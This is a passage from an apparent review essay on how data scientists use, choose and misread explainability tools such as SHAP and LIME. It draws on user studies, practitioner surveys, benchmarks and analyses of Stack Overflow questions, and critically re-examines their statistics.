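| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model charts | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

The group without ready-made explanations did 15 to 18 percentage points better than the others. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that seems good enough. Clear charts made people think they had seen all they needed, while the group without them read documentation and wrote code. The researchers had expected interactive tools to encourage more careful thought, but participants found them tiring, and one complained of "a ton of colors + words + toggles".

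The scores of the groups with tools look even worse compared with random guessing, which would get 40% because two of the five options for each question counted as correct. People could score near 40% if they studied the charts and were misled by them, or if they barely looked. The researchers advertised on sites such as Reddit and paid participants with a 25-dollar gift card, which may have attracted some people who cared little about the answers. Random assignment should have spread these people evenly across the groups. The harder version without charts may have led more of them to drop out, although that group still had 25 people, as many as any other.

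The comparison group also had some explanations, since its members received code for ranking the features and could ask for hints, one of which included an explanation chart. They used about three hints each, while those with the additive model or SHAP charts used about 1.5. The experiment therefore compares finished charts with explanations that people had to produce or request. It is good evidence that finished charts can make people stop too early, but it doesn't show that practitioners would be better off without explanations.

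The 2024 results on self-ratings also seem to contradict the 2020 survey, because people who were more confident in their answers scored lower, with a correlation of −0.25. However, the earlier survey mostly asked people to read values off a chart, while the later one asked them to reason about the data and the model. The correlation also combines all five groups, and the group without ready-made charts was both more accurate and less confident than the others. That difference would produce a negative correlation even if confidence and accuracy were unrelated within each group.

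### A test that practitioners passed

Practitioners did much better on a test in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). The researchers watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The participants then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the model's explanations, using SHAP or any other method they liked. The 11 whom the researchers classed as novices got 80.9% right, and the 12 experts got 74.2%. Average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both groups.

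High confidence was much better justified in this study. Participants had a tutorial and spent about a third of a session lasting more than an hour exploring SHAP charts, while researchers prompted them to think aloud. The 2024 participants spent less than five minutes on their questions when they had a tool. The scores are not directly comparable because the questions differed, but differences in time and attention probably explain part of the gap. Novices who had called some of the complex charts cluttered or confusing read them more accurately by the end.

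Answering questions about a chart is still easier than knowing what its numbers mean. One of the experts had read the tutorial but was unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the change in the output for each unit of a feature. A SHAP value is instead the amount of the output credited to a feature. A data scientist can correctly pick out the longest bar without knowing this, and many in the 2020 survey presumably did.

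*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a user study in which people found SHAP explanations much harder to comprehend for cases near the model's decision boundary, where a small change can reverse the outcome. A loan applicant who narrowly misses approval is one such case, and has particularly good reason to want an explanation. A practitioner who has learned to read SHAP on easy examples may therefore overestimate how well she will read it on close decisions. Participants predicted the model's behavior better when they also saw explanations of its mistakes and of similar cases with a different outcome, especially with LIME.

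### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or who used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with more experience were also slightly less confident in the explanations and the model, and less willing to deploy it. But one participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in a manipulated chart.

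Weber's more experienced participants were more confident that they could interpret LIME and SHAP, and half of them saw at least some benefit in using the tools to find faults. Less experienced participants ranged from uncertain to sceptical. These results can be consistent with the 2020 survey, because someone can be confident in her reading of a chart and doubt the model for that reason. Weber alternatively suggests that experienced developers already suspect a particular fault and use explanations to confirm it. If so, they may find the tools useful but miss faults they didn't think to look for.

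Experience didn't stop people in the 2024 experiment from settling for good-enough answers, although those who had spent more hours with such tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked most obvious on the chart.

In the *Titanic* study, novices scored 6.7 percentage points higher than experts, a gap of less than one question out of ten. With 23 people, the 95% confidence interval for the novices' advantage runs from about −8 to +21 points, so the study doesn't establish that novices read SHAP better. The labels "novice" and "expert" are also relative, since all the participants were between 21 and 30 years old and Naqvi and colleagues divided them mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge.

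The interviews and observations are more informative than the scores because they show the two groups making different mistakes. Novices tended to misuse SHAP by treating its charts as the truth about the model, and often justified their answers with nothing else. Experts tended towards disuse, skimming the charts and preferring their own code. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these problems apart. People in the 2020 survey made the opposite mistake, blaming the model for a false explanation.

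Naqvi and colleagues also found that self-ratings can be a poor measure of experience. They first recruited through public forums and asked people to rate their own AI skills, and almost everyone gave high ratings. Interviews showed that most of these recruits knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers dropped the self-rating scale, discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. Other online surveys of "practitioners" may include similar people, and without interviews, researchers have little chance of identifying them.

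### Language models that describe the charts

A language model could help people who misread charts by describing the charts in words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this with 128 online participants, treating them as end users, not practitioners. Each participant saw seven explanation charts, including examples of LIME and SHAP, once without a description and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that can read images. The descriptions covered what the AI system was for, how to read the chart, what the chart meant in this case and why it was useful.

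With the descriptions, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. Trust in the model's prediction, rated in a similar way, rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and people with the least previous exposure to XAI gained the most.

These outcomes are perceived understanding and perceived trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design didn't measure understanding objectively. They didn't ask participants questions with known answers about the charts, so the descriptions may have improved participants' understanding or only their opinion of it. They also calculated that perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust, but this relates one self-rating to another.

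The descriptions could also have raised trust without explaining anything. The researchers had told the language model to present each chart as a decision support tool and to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy. Its description of a heatmap for finding defects in circuit boards ended by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection rate from 82% to 93%. This improvement is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone read the heatmap.

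Participants' accounts of their own backgrounds are also open to doubt. Of the 128 people, 59.4% said they used XAI tools at least once a week, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample that excluded people with doctorates. Many may have thought the term included ordinary chatbots.

A stronger test would give people a chart with a known fault, such as the spike at age 38, and ask what they would do about it. A language model's output might include a warning that the spike looks like a data error, or a plausible but made-up reason why 38-year-olds earn more. Some of the data scientists made up such reasons for other patterns in 2020. Either output could make people feel they understood the model being explained better, but only the warning would help them find the fault.

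## Finding and choosing an explanation method

Researchers who test how well practitioners understand explanations usually choose the tool for them. At work, practitioners have to find a method themselves, set its parameters and decide whether to believe the result. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people about these steps and asked each to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method.

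The paper's main results cover the 34 of 43 respondents who had used post-hoc methods. The other nine had used only interpretable models. Of the 34, 24 (70.6%) worked in academia and six (17.6%) in industry, and about three quarters had more than three years' experience in machine learning. The survey therefore mostly covers fairly experienced researchers who use explanation methods, and provides only weak evidence about companies.

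### The barriers they reported

The survey listed seven difficulties, and respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Difficulty | Share of the 34 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% | 15 |
| Fitting the method into an existing workflow or system | 38.2% | 13 |
| Computing resources or data | 29.4% | 10 |
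| Choosing the method's parameters | 26.5% | 9 |
| Knowing which method to choose | 23.5% | 8 |
| Finding an easy off-the-shelf implementation | 11.8% | 4 |

Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But nearly four times as many people had trouble checking an explanation (the top row) as had trouble finding code to produce one (the bottom row). Choosing a method or its parameters fell in between, with nine to 17 people reporting trouble, depending on how many reported both.

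The figure for difficulty finding code probably understates the problem among practitioners in general. Anyone who gave up because they couldn't find an implementation would have had no project to describe. About half the respondents had also picked their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, which helps explain why few of them complained about the implementation. Even developers who find code may struggle to install it or make it work with a particular model.

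The figure for choosing a method may also be too low, because people who pick a familiar method without considering others won't feel they had trouble choosing.

Fifteen respondents reported difficulty explaining results, but only ten said their explanations were meant for non-experts. At least five of the 15 were therefore working for other audiences, such as doctors or fellow researchers.

### Choosing by ease and popularity

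When respondents gave their reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, 29.4% rigorous research and testing, and 23.5% a user-friendly interface.

Ease of use is a sensible reason to choose a method in some projects. A developer who wants a quick hint about a bug may do better with a well-documented method than with a more rigorous one she sets up wrongly. Popularity has advantages too, since other users will have reported many of the software's faults and colleagues may already know how to read the charts. But popularity is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful, especially if many users chose the method because it was popular. Some of the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues watched in 2020 trusted SHAP because it was popular.

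Although popularity influences their choices, the 34 respondents named 40 different methods. The 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of this variety may be legitimate, because a radiologist's image classifier and a bank's loan model need different explanations. The total also depends on whether variants of SHAP count as one method or several. Still, practitioners who want to follow common practice will find it hard to identify.

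The managers and engineers Decker and colleagues interviewed wanted a single interface for combining the many explanation methods. Some also doubted that the methods would work for complex models, or objected to the strict assumptions behind many of them. A common interface would make it easier to try several methods but wouldn't resolve these concerns.

After choosing a method, a practitioner has to choose its parameters. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody has made explicit what aspect of the explanation LIME's neighbourhood width is supposed to control. Tuning a predictive model is easier because a developer can try several settings and keep the one that predicts best on unseen data. There are usually no correct answers to compare an explanation with.

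Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) assumed in *Compare-xAI* that practitioners commonly use explanation methods with their default settings, and they knew of no precise method or public tool for tuning them. About half the methods they examined had at least one parameter to set, and changing it would affect the performance of some of these methods.

### Checking whether an explanation is correct

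Respondents most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge (44.1%). Others ran sanity checks suited to the problem (38.2%), used a quantitative metric (35.3%) or did a user study (11.8%), and some used more than one method. Eight people (23.5%) did not check. Five of them assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, and the other three weren't sure.

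Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge mainly tests its plausibility. A doctor can say whether it makes sense for blood pressure to predict a disease, but not whether the model uses blood pressure. An expert's objection is still useful because it means something is wrong with the model, the data or the explanation, but approval is weak evidence of faithfulness. The share of respondents who never tested faithfulness may therefore be well above 23.5%.

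Even so, 26 people (76.5%) said the method had significantly or moderately helped them achieve their goals. At least seven of them also said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality.

Whether those answers conflict depends on the goal. Debugging was a goal for 52.9% of respondents, and a developer who finds and fixes a fault can see that the explanation helped, even if she never tested its faithfulness. Enhancing trust was a goal for 58.8%, and even a wrong explanation can achieve that. The same share wanted to understand patterns in their data. This is riskier without a check, because an explanation describes the model, which may have learned the patterns badly. The survey had one question about helpfulness for all these goals, so the 76.5% combines benefits that people could verify with those they could not.

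Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The figure is good evidence that most of these respondents were satisfied, but much weaker evidence that their satisfaction was justified.

### Why few people use metrics

Although researchers have produced plenty of metrics for explanations, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 35.3% of respondents used one. They claim that practitioners ignore metrics "because they lack proven relevance to their real-world workflows".

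The published questions covered how people had evaluated their explanations and what difficulties they had met, but not why they had left out metrics. They may have been unaware of metrics rather than ignoring them. This would explain at least as well why 15 people said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, since people can only ignore metrics they have heard of. But someone who knew of several tests of faithfulness and couldn't tell which to trust might give the same answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that these tests measure different things, so one method can pass some and fail others.

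Another possible reason is that tests of faithfulness can take a lot of computation. Some run the model repeatedly with parts of the input removed, and others retrain it from scratch. Ten respondents already lacked the computing resources or data they needed for the explanation method itself.

Evaluation metrics may also go unused because they are inconvenient, even if practitioners consider them relevant. In *Why Should I Choose You?*, Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022) observed that the explanation libraries of the time, such as AI Explainability 360 and Alibi, collected many methods but didn't evaluate the results automatically. People who choose a method because it is easy to run are unlikely to write their own code to test it. Libraries may have improved since then.

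The contrast between academia and practice is also doubtful here, because most of the respondents were academics. If these academics are the practitioners who ignore the metrics, the distance between research and "real-world workflows" can't fully explain why they do.

Moshkovitz and colleagues may well be right that the relevance of most metrics is unproven, but that may not be why people don't use them. A follow-up survey could ask non-users which metrics they knew, whether they had tried any and why they had stopped. If they doubt the metrics' relevance, researchers need to show that a better score leads to better debugging or decisions. Adding a fast, well-documented metric to a popular package would help more if people don't know about the metrics or are put off by the time and effort they take.

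### The nine who used only interpretable models

The nine respondents who used only interpretable models were happier with the results. Seven said the method had helped significantly, and two said it had helped moderately. Six of the nine cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice, compared with ten of the 34 who used post-hoc methods. None lacked computing resources or an off-the-shelf implementation.

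None of the nine used a quantitative metric either. Moshkovitz and colleagues say this is because an interpretable model's explanation is faithful by construction, so there was nothing to verify. That is reasonable for a short formula or a small decision tree, but three of the nine said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. They may have meant whether the explanation was useful or easy to follow, which a readable formula doesn't guarantee.

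The comparison is fragile because one group has only nine people. In that group, 77.8% reported significant help, compared with 44.1% of the 34, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The groups also differed in experience. Four of the nine had more than nine years and none had less than three, whereas about a quarter of the 34 had less than three. People may also use interpretable models mainly for problems where such models work well, and avoid them for images or long texts. The 34 also include nine other respondents who used interpretable models alongside post-hoc methods, so the comparison doesn't separate everyone who used an interpretable model from everyone who didn't.

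The results are a reason to consider a readable model before looking for a way to explain an unreadable one, but they don't show that the 34 would have been more satisfied if they had switched.

### Where all the methods come from

Moshkovitz and colleagues studied what researchers work on by collecting 617 explainability papers from six recent editions of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. By Gemini's count, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 17% proposed a new way to evaluate explanations, 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined their goal.

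The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%, so the smaller percentages are rough. The majority for new methods is large enough that it would remain even if many of the answers were wrong. Papers from two other conferences also showed a majority for new methods, with 77% in computer vision and 66% in language processing.

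Seventy-seven percent of the 617 papers is about 475, which helps explain why practitioners face so many options. But only a quarter of the 617 were presented as mainly about post-hoc explanations, and about 18% (some 110 papers) were mainly about feature attribution, the kind of explanation that most of the 34 respondents used. Many new methods also never become usable software. The count is therefore better evidence of what researchers get published than of how many tools a developer has to compare. Even so, 110 papers are far more than a developer could read before choosing a tool.

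Belaid and colleagues point out that researchers often propose a method together with tests that highlight its advantages over earlier work. Cugny and colleagues similarly note that comparisons often accompany a new method or metric, and that the results may not hold for another dataset or model. A developer who reads several such papers may find a different method ranked best in each. There are larger comparisons, such as a benchmark of 17 methods in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* by Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), who blame narrow studies for leaving practitioners confused.

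Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to prioritize definitions and evaluation over new methods. One objection they discuss is that if many existing methods are broken, it may be better to abandon them and explore new ideas than to build theory around them. They reply that foundations could be clear goals and tests for future methods, not necessarily theorems about existing ones. Another objection is that a rough method can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They accept this but think strong foundations will save more effort in the long run. The survey gives this second objection some support, since most respondents said today's methods had helped them.

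One objection to the programme proposed by Moshkovitz and colleagues is that deep learning also developed its methods first and its theory later. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether a new model predicted better. Explanation research has no comparable signal, they argue, so new methods pile up without replacing old ones. This is a good reply, but it supports only part of their programme. If agreed tests allowed deep learning to advance without an agreed theory, explanation research may need tests that predict usefulness much more urgently than it needs a formal definition of an explanation.

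### Software that recommends a method

Some researchers have tried to make it easier to choose among existing methods. In 2022, Cugny and colleagues introduced AutoXAI, which recommends an explanation method and its parameters. They wanted to automate work that data scientists otherwise do by hand: finding methods that suit the data and model, making sure the explanation answers the right question, picking suitable metrics and tuning each candidate.

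The AutoXAI paper gives the example of a data scientist, Alice, whose colleague Bob is a physician. Bob uses a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes and wants to know how each patient's measurements influence the prediction. The data contain ten features for each of 442 patients. Bob needs explanations that are faithful to the model, don't change completely when a blood measurement is slightly off, and are short enough to read. AutoXAI works in four steps.

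1. Alice describes the data and model, selects the question she wants answered and the form of explanation, and sets a weight for each quality that Bob needs.
2. The software discards methods and metrics that don't fit. LIME and Kernel SHAP remain among the candidates.
3. For each candidate, it tries a set of parameters, produces explanations, scores them with the metrics and uses the combined score to pick the next parameters to try.
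4. It ranks the tuned candidates and recommends the best.

The weights can determine which method scores higher. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for faithfulness, 0.5 for stability and 0.6 for brevity, while another scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. With a simple average, the second wins by 0.77 to 0.67. If faithfulness counts four times as much as each of the others, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.73. To set the weights, Alice would have to know how much faithfulness Bob can give up for a shorter explanation, and it may be that neither of them knows.

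AutoXAI's recommendation is also only as good as the metrics it uses. A method that gave every patient the same one-word explanation would score well on stability and brevity but be useless. AutoXAI makes the search faster, but someone who doesn't know how to judge an explanation will have trouble deciding what it should search for.

Belaid and colleagues built Compare-xAI, a public benchmark with an interactive website. Its first version ran more than 16 post-hoc methods through more than 22 small tests from earlier research. Each test consists of a dataset, a model and a pattern that a correct explanation should show. In one test, the model's output is 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and zero otherwise. The two symptoms affect the output equally, so an explanation should give them equal importance. Another test adds 10 to the output if the patient has a cough, so the explanation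 should rank cough above fever. Some methods for explaining decision trees fail such simple tests because their results depend on the structure of the tree.

The researchers ran each method once, with default settings, to imitate a typical user. They left out tests where two opposite explanations could both be defended. This keeps the scoring fair but makes the benchmark of little use for disputed questions.

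The website shows researchers the result of every test, practitioners the scores for five categories, and newcomers to XAI a single "comprehensibility" score. No method passed every test, and half had comprehensibility scores between 0.70 and 0.85. Although these scores are similar, the gap between a method's best and worst category averaged about 72 percentage points. For a developer who worries about small changes in the data, the stability score is therefore much more useful than the comprehensibility score. The number of tests also varied by method, averaging about 12, because not every method works with every model.

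The name "comprehensibility" is misleading because Belaid and colleagues deliberately excluded human evaluation from the benchmark and surveyed no one for it. They based the score on the assumption that each failed test means extra work for the user, such as running the method several times and averaging the results. A method could pass every test and still produce charts that people misread, as many did with SHAP in a 2020 study. Belaid and colleagues' account of practitioners' difficulties relies partly on that study, so their account isn't independent evidence that practitioners struggle to choose a method.

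A benchmark of this kind also needs maintenance, because packages change and new methods appear. Belaid and colleagues planned to keep theirs up to date, but the project's directory page on Good First Issue, *Karim-53/Compare-xAI*, dates the last code change to January 2024. *XAI-Units* (2025) presents a newer open-source Python package that tests attribution methods on models built to behave in known ways. Developers can add their own methods and metrics. The paper doesn't claim to give a definitive ranking, and it describes its evaluation as purely technical.

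None of this work shows that practitioners choose better with help. Cugny and colleagues demonstrated AutoXAI on two use cases. These can show that its recommendations fit the stated needs, but not that data scientists would have chosen worse without it. Compare-xAI and XAI-Units test the methods but don't study the people choosing between them.

An experiment could fill this gap by giving two groups of data scientists the same faulty model and letting only one group use a selection aid. Researchers would compare how many people in each group found the fault and how long they took. The aid could plausibly help by steering people away from a method that fails on their kind of data. But a recommended method with a high score might also make people stop looking too early, as finished charts did in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues.

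## Getting explanation tools to work

After choosing an explanation method, a developer still has to make the software run on her own model. Trouble at this stage is common: 38.2% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents had difficulty with workflows or systems. That figure doesn't show what went wrong, but questions on public forums are more specific because people asking for help usually describe the fault and include their code.

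For *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) collected questions about explanation tools from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A July 2024 copy of the site contained 695 questions with at least one of nine tags for explanation methods. The researchers removed 21 duplicates and 11 questions that described no difficulty, leaving 663, mostly about SHAP or LIME. Two people sorted these into seven types of problem and, after discussing a trial batch of 50, agreed closely on the rest.

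### Seven kinds of problem

*Compatibility* problems occur when an explanation tool doesn't work with a particular model or software package. One developer wanted to explain a stacked classifier, which feeds the predictions of several models into a final model. The developer used TreeExplainer, a part of the SHAP package that calculates Shapley values quickly by using the structure of decision trees. It stopped with an error because a stack is not a tree, even if some of its parts are. Kernel SHAP could have handled the stack, since it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but it is slower and its results are approximate.

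*Model integration* problems occur when a tool works in general but doesn't suit the model's structure or the surrounding software. Roy and colleagues' main example is a developer who struggled to apply SHAP to a text classifier. Other developers wanted to use LIME on data recorded over time. LIME explains a text by leaving out words, but it is less obvious how to leave out part of a heart-rate recording.

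These two types are hard to tell apart because either can produce an error message. Together they account for 51% of the questions, a more reliable figure than the share for either type alone.

*Installation* problems prevent the tool from starting. SHAP relies on other packages, such as NumPy, which handles numerical data in Python. One developer's SHAP code failed because it used "np.int", a name that newer versions of NumPy no longer accept.

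*Plotting* problems affect the charts. One developer's SHAP chart came out entirely grey instead of red and blue. These colours often show whether a feature's value is high or low, so the grey chart lacked information readers need. But Roy and colleagues also cite a question about how to interpret a SHAP chart as an example of a plotting problem, so some of the people counted here may have had a working chart that they didn't understand.

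The *Performance* category is meant to cover problems with time and memory, such as slow calculations by DeepExplainer, SHAP's estimator for neural networks. But the researchers also included cases in which LIME showed a different probability from the classifier it was explaining. A developer who asks about this mismatch may have noticed that the explanation doesn't describe the model, which is a different problem from slow speed.

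*Data transformation* problems involve converting or combining data and results. Suppose a model sorts loans into "repaid", "late" and "defaulted". SHAP explains the probability of each class separately, and one developer asked how to merge such results into a single set. Adding them up doesn't work because the three probabilities always total 1, so a feature's credits for the three classes total zero. Income might get +0.20 for "repaid", −0.05 for "late" and −0.15 for "defaulted". Averaging the sizes without their signs gives 0.13, which shows how much income matters overall but not which outcome it makes more likely.

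*Disagreement* problems arise when explanations conflict. Roy and colleagues describe their example as SHAP and LIME ranking one model's features differently. But the title of the question they cite, "Shouldn't the variables ranking be the same for MLP and RF?", compares two models, a neural network and a random forest. Two models can make similar predictions from different features, so each ranking could be faithful to its own model.

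### Which questions got answers

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted, usually because it solved the problem.

| Problem | Share of the 663 questions | With an accepted answer | With no answer | Median wait for an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model integration | 31.07% | 26.21% | 49.51% | 13.3 hours |
| Plotting | 30.01% | 39.70% | 35.68% | 8.7 hours |
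| Compatibility | 20.36% | 20.59% | 40.59% | 6.7 hours |
| Installation | 8.14% | 24.07% | 35.19% | 35.2 hours |
| Performance | 6.78% | 28.89% | 44.44% | 3.2 hours |
| Disagreement | 2.11% | 35.71% | 21.43% | 7.5 hours |
| Data transformation | 1.50% | 10.00% | 70.00% | not given |

Overall, about 29% of the questions had an accepted answer and about 42% had no answer. Roy and colleagues treat few accepted answers, many unanswered questions and long waits as signs of a severe problem. Among the four largest groups, integration had the most unanswered questions, compatibility had the fewest accepted answers, and installation had by far the longest wait. Roy and colleagues conclude that model integration is the most severe problem, but the results in the table are less clear-cut.

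Factors other than a problem's difficulty also affect these measures. Someone may solve the problem alone and never return to the site, or describe it so badly that nobody can help. The waiting times are especially unreliable because they cover only questions with an accepted answer, of which there are just 13 about installation and five about disagreement.

The paper's abstract lists disagreement as one of the two most prevalent problems, although it accounts for only 14 of the 663 questions. The conclusion states that disagreement questions had low acceptance rates and often went unanswered, but in the data they had the smallest share of unanswered questions and the second-highest share of accepted answers.

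### A larger collection of questions

In *Exploring the black box*, Sayyadnejad, Asgari and colleagues (2025) analysed 999 questions about XAI posted between 2015 and 2023 on three Stack Exchange forums (Stack Overflow, Artificial Intelligence and Data Science). They used software that groups texts by shared words to sort the questions into ten topics, then read about 280 of the questions to divide the topics further.

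Troubleshooting made up 38.1% of the questions, interpreting features 20.2%, and charts 14.3%. The two largest subtopics, with 8.7% each, were errors while running a tool and changes to a chart's appearance, such as enlarging the font. About 60% of the questions were about how to do something, 21% were about why something had happened, and 16% were about what something was or meant.

Both studies found that developers mostly asked for help with running the software and drawing the charts. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two collections of questions overlap. About 500 of the 999 questions were tagged SHAP and about 110 were tagged LIME, and many of these must also be among Roy and colleagues' 663.

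The most informative difference is the 20.2% of questions about interpreting features, such as how SHAP calculates its base value or why its scores differ from a model's own importance scores. None of Roy and colleagues' seven types covers difficulty understanding a result, so their figures probably make practitioners' difficulties look more technical than they are.

Sayyadnejad and colleagues also ranked six packages by difficulty, averaging the share of questions without an accepted answer and the wait for an accepted answer. The hardest was DALEX, a package for explaining predictive models, followed by LIME and AIF360, a toolkit for detecting and reducing bias. DALEX's median wait was more than nine days, but this is based on only about four answers, because 80% of its roughly 20 questions had no accepted answer. AIF360 had about 13 questions, and 46% had no accepted answer, the lowest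 share of the six packages.

About 85% of questions about LIME had no accepted answer, compared with 70% for SHAP. Nearly half the LIME questions concerned difficulties with particular models. LIME can in principle explain any model, but the software needs the model's inputs and outputs in a form it can handle. In one case, the version of LIME for the R programming language couldn't explain an XGBoost model that predicted counts.

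XAI questions also lacked an accepted answer more often than machine-learning questions in an earlier study (72.7% compared with 61%), and the typical wait was about 20 hours instead of four. Sayyadnejad and colleagues attribute this to the youth of the field. A shortage of people who know the packages would have the same effect, even if the problems were no harder. Questions about software that builds machine-learning models automatically lacked an accepted answer about as often (73%), but the wait was only seven hours.

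### What practitioners called the worst problem

Roy and colleagues also surveyed 52 people who had used explanation methods, including 19 academics and 16 machine-learning engineers or consultants. Respondents rated how severe each of the seven problems was and named the one that had affected them most.

| Problem | Share of forum questions | Named as the worst problem | Rated highly or extremely severe |
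|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 2.11% | 36.54% | 48.1% |
| Model integration | 31.07% | 19.23% | 42.3% |
| Installation | 8.14% | 11.54% | 38.5% |
| Performance | 6.78% | 9.62% | 19.2% |
| Compatibility | 20.36% | 7.69% | 38.5% |
| Plotting | 30.01% | 5.77% | 23.1% |
| Data transformation | 1.50% | 5.77% | 25.0% |

The ratings come from the paper's chart, which sometimes contradicts the text. For example, according to the text, 42.31% of respondents rated performance problems as highly severe, but in the chart this share chose "moderately severe".

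Disagreement's lead over integration is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Nineteen people named disagreement and ten named integration, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The severity ratings were closer, as 25 people rated disagreement highly or extremely severe and 22 rated integration that way. Respondents were also divided about disagreement, with 22 calling it extremely severe and eight saying it was not severe at all. Some of those eight may have used only one method and so never seen SHAP and LIME contradict each other.

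Only four of the 52 respondents (7.69%) found XAI techniques easy to use. Another 46.15% found them somewhat difficult, 25% difficult and 21.15% very difficult. Because three of these four answers are degrees of difficulty, the 46% who answered "difficult" or "very difficult" are better evidence of serious trouble than the 92% who reported any difficulty.

The researchers then proposed 12 improvements. Better documentation and tutorials had the most support, with 55.77% strongly agreeing, followed by clearer guidance on best practices (48.07%) and simpler setup (40.38%). Respondents could agree that documentation should be better without giving anything up, and documentation may not be enough. The data scientists in the 2020 census exercise had a printed tutorial and still missed most of the faults. None of the proposals dealt with conflicting explanations, so the ranking can't show whether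 respondents would rather have better documentation or more consistent explanations.

### Why the forum and the survey differ

Disagreement between explanations accounts for one forum question in 47, but more than a third of survey respondents named it as their worst problem. Roy and colleagues suggest that people first have to deal with technical faults, and that conflicting explanations become their main concern once the tools work. This is plausible, since nobody can compare SHAP with LIME until both run. If it is right, experienced users should name disagreement more often than beginners. The researchers asked about experience but don't report this comparison.

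A simpler explanation is that forums attract questions that somebody can answer. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, describe Stack Overflow as a site for practical, well-defined programming problems. An error message from TreeExplainer fits that description. A developer who wants to know which explanation of a refused loan to trust, SHAP's or LIME's, can't settle the question by fixing her code, so she may not post it.

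Sayyadnejad and colleagues' examples support this explanation. They illustrate their category of general concepts with six questions, such as why anyone needs explainable AI, all from the Artificial Intelligence or Data Science forums. These are only examples, not counts, but they suggest that people choose a forum to suit the question. The high answer rate for questions about disagreement also fits, because the few that reach Stack Overflow may be the ones that have an answer. The question about the neural network and the random forest is one of these.

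The simpler explanation accounts for the low forum figure and requires no assumption about the order in which people meet problems. It doesn't explain why so many survey respondents chose disagreement. They may have chosen it because a rare problem can do the most damage. A developer can see that an installation has failed, but may act on a wrong explanation without knowing it.

The survey may also have led people to choose disagreement by listing it as an option. Some of the researchers had already published on the subject, and they found a quarter of the respondents through personal contacts and referrals. The order was different in answers to an open question about the one thing people would change. Easier use and installation came first (23.1%), followed by better charts (17.3%), disagreement (15.4%) and integration (13.5%). So about eight people raised disagreement themselves, compared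 with the 19 who picked it from the list. But people asked for one change may name something they think developers can fix, even if another problem troubles them more.

The evidence for integration problems is stronger. They were the most common problem on the forum and ranked second in the survey, and they resemble the workflow problems that Moshkovitz and colleagues found.

### Forum questions since the arrival of chatbots

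Developers now take many of these questions to chatbots. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users posted about 1.34 million questions on Stack Overflow in 2022, 109,000 in 2025 and 1,442 in July 2026, not counting deleted questions. The steepest fall came after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but chatbots are not the only cause, since the number of questions had already been falling for years and many users found the moderators hostile.

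Sayyadnejad and colleagues found that XAI questions peaked in the second half of 2022, so most of the questions in both collections probably date from before chatbots became a common source of help. They are a good record of what went wrong with these tools then, but they don't reliably show how often each problem occurs now.

A new count of forum questions wouldn't solve this, because the mix of questions has changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mainly about Python. The share of basic questions fell from an average of about 33% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. A developer who wants a larger font on a SHAP chart now has little reason to wait nine hours for an answer on a forum. Plotting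 problems would therefore probably look rarer in a new count, even if just as many developers had them.

The people asking questions have also changed. Kim and colleagues compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release and found that users who had mainly asked questions now asked fewer, while those who had mainly answered asked as many as before, increasingly about new subjects. The remaining questions are therefore better evidence about experienced users than about beginners.

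*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that the site may have become more valuable to researchers because the remaining questions are longer, harder and more informative. That is a good argument for using them to study difficult problems, but it doesn't help researchers estimate how common a problem is, because conversations with chatbots are private.

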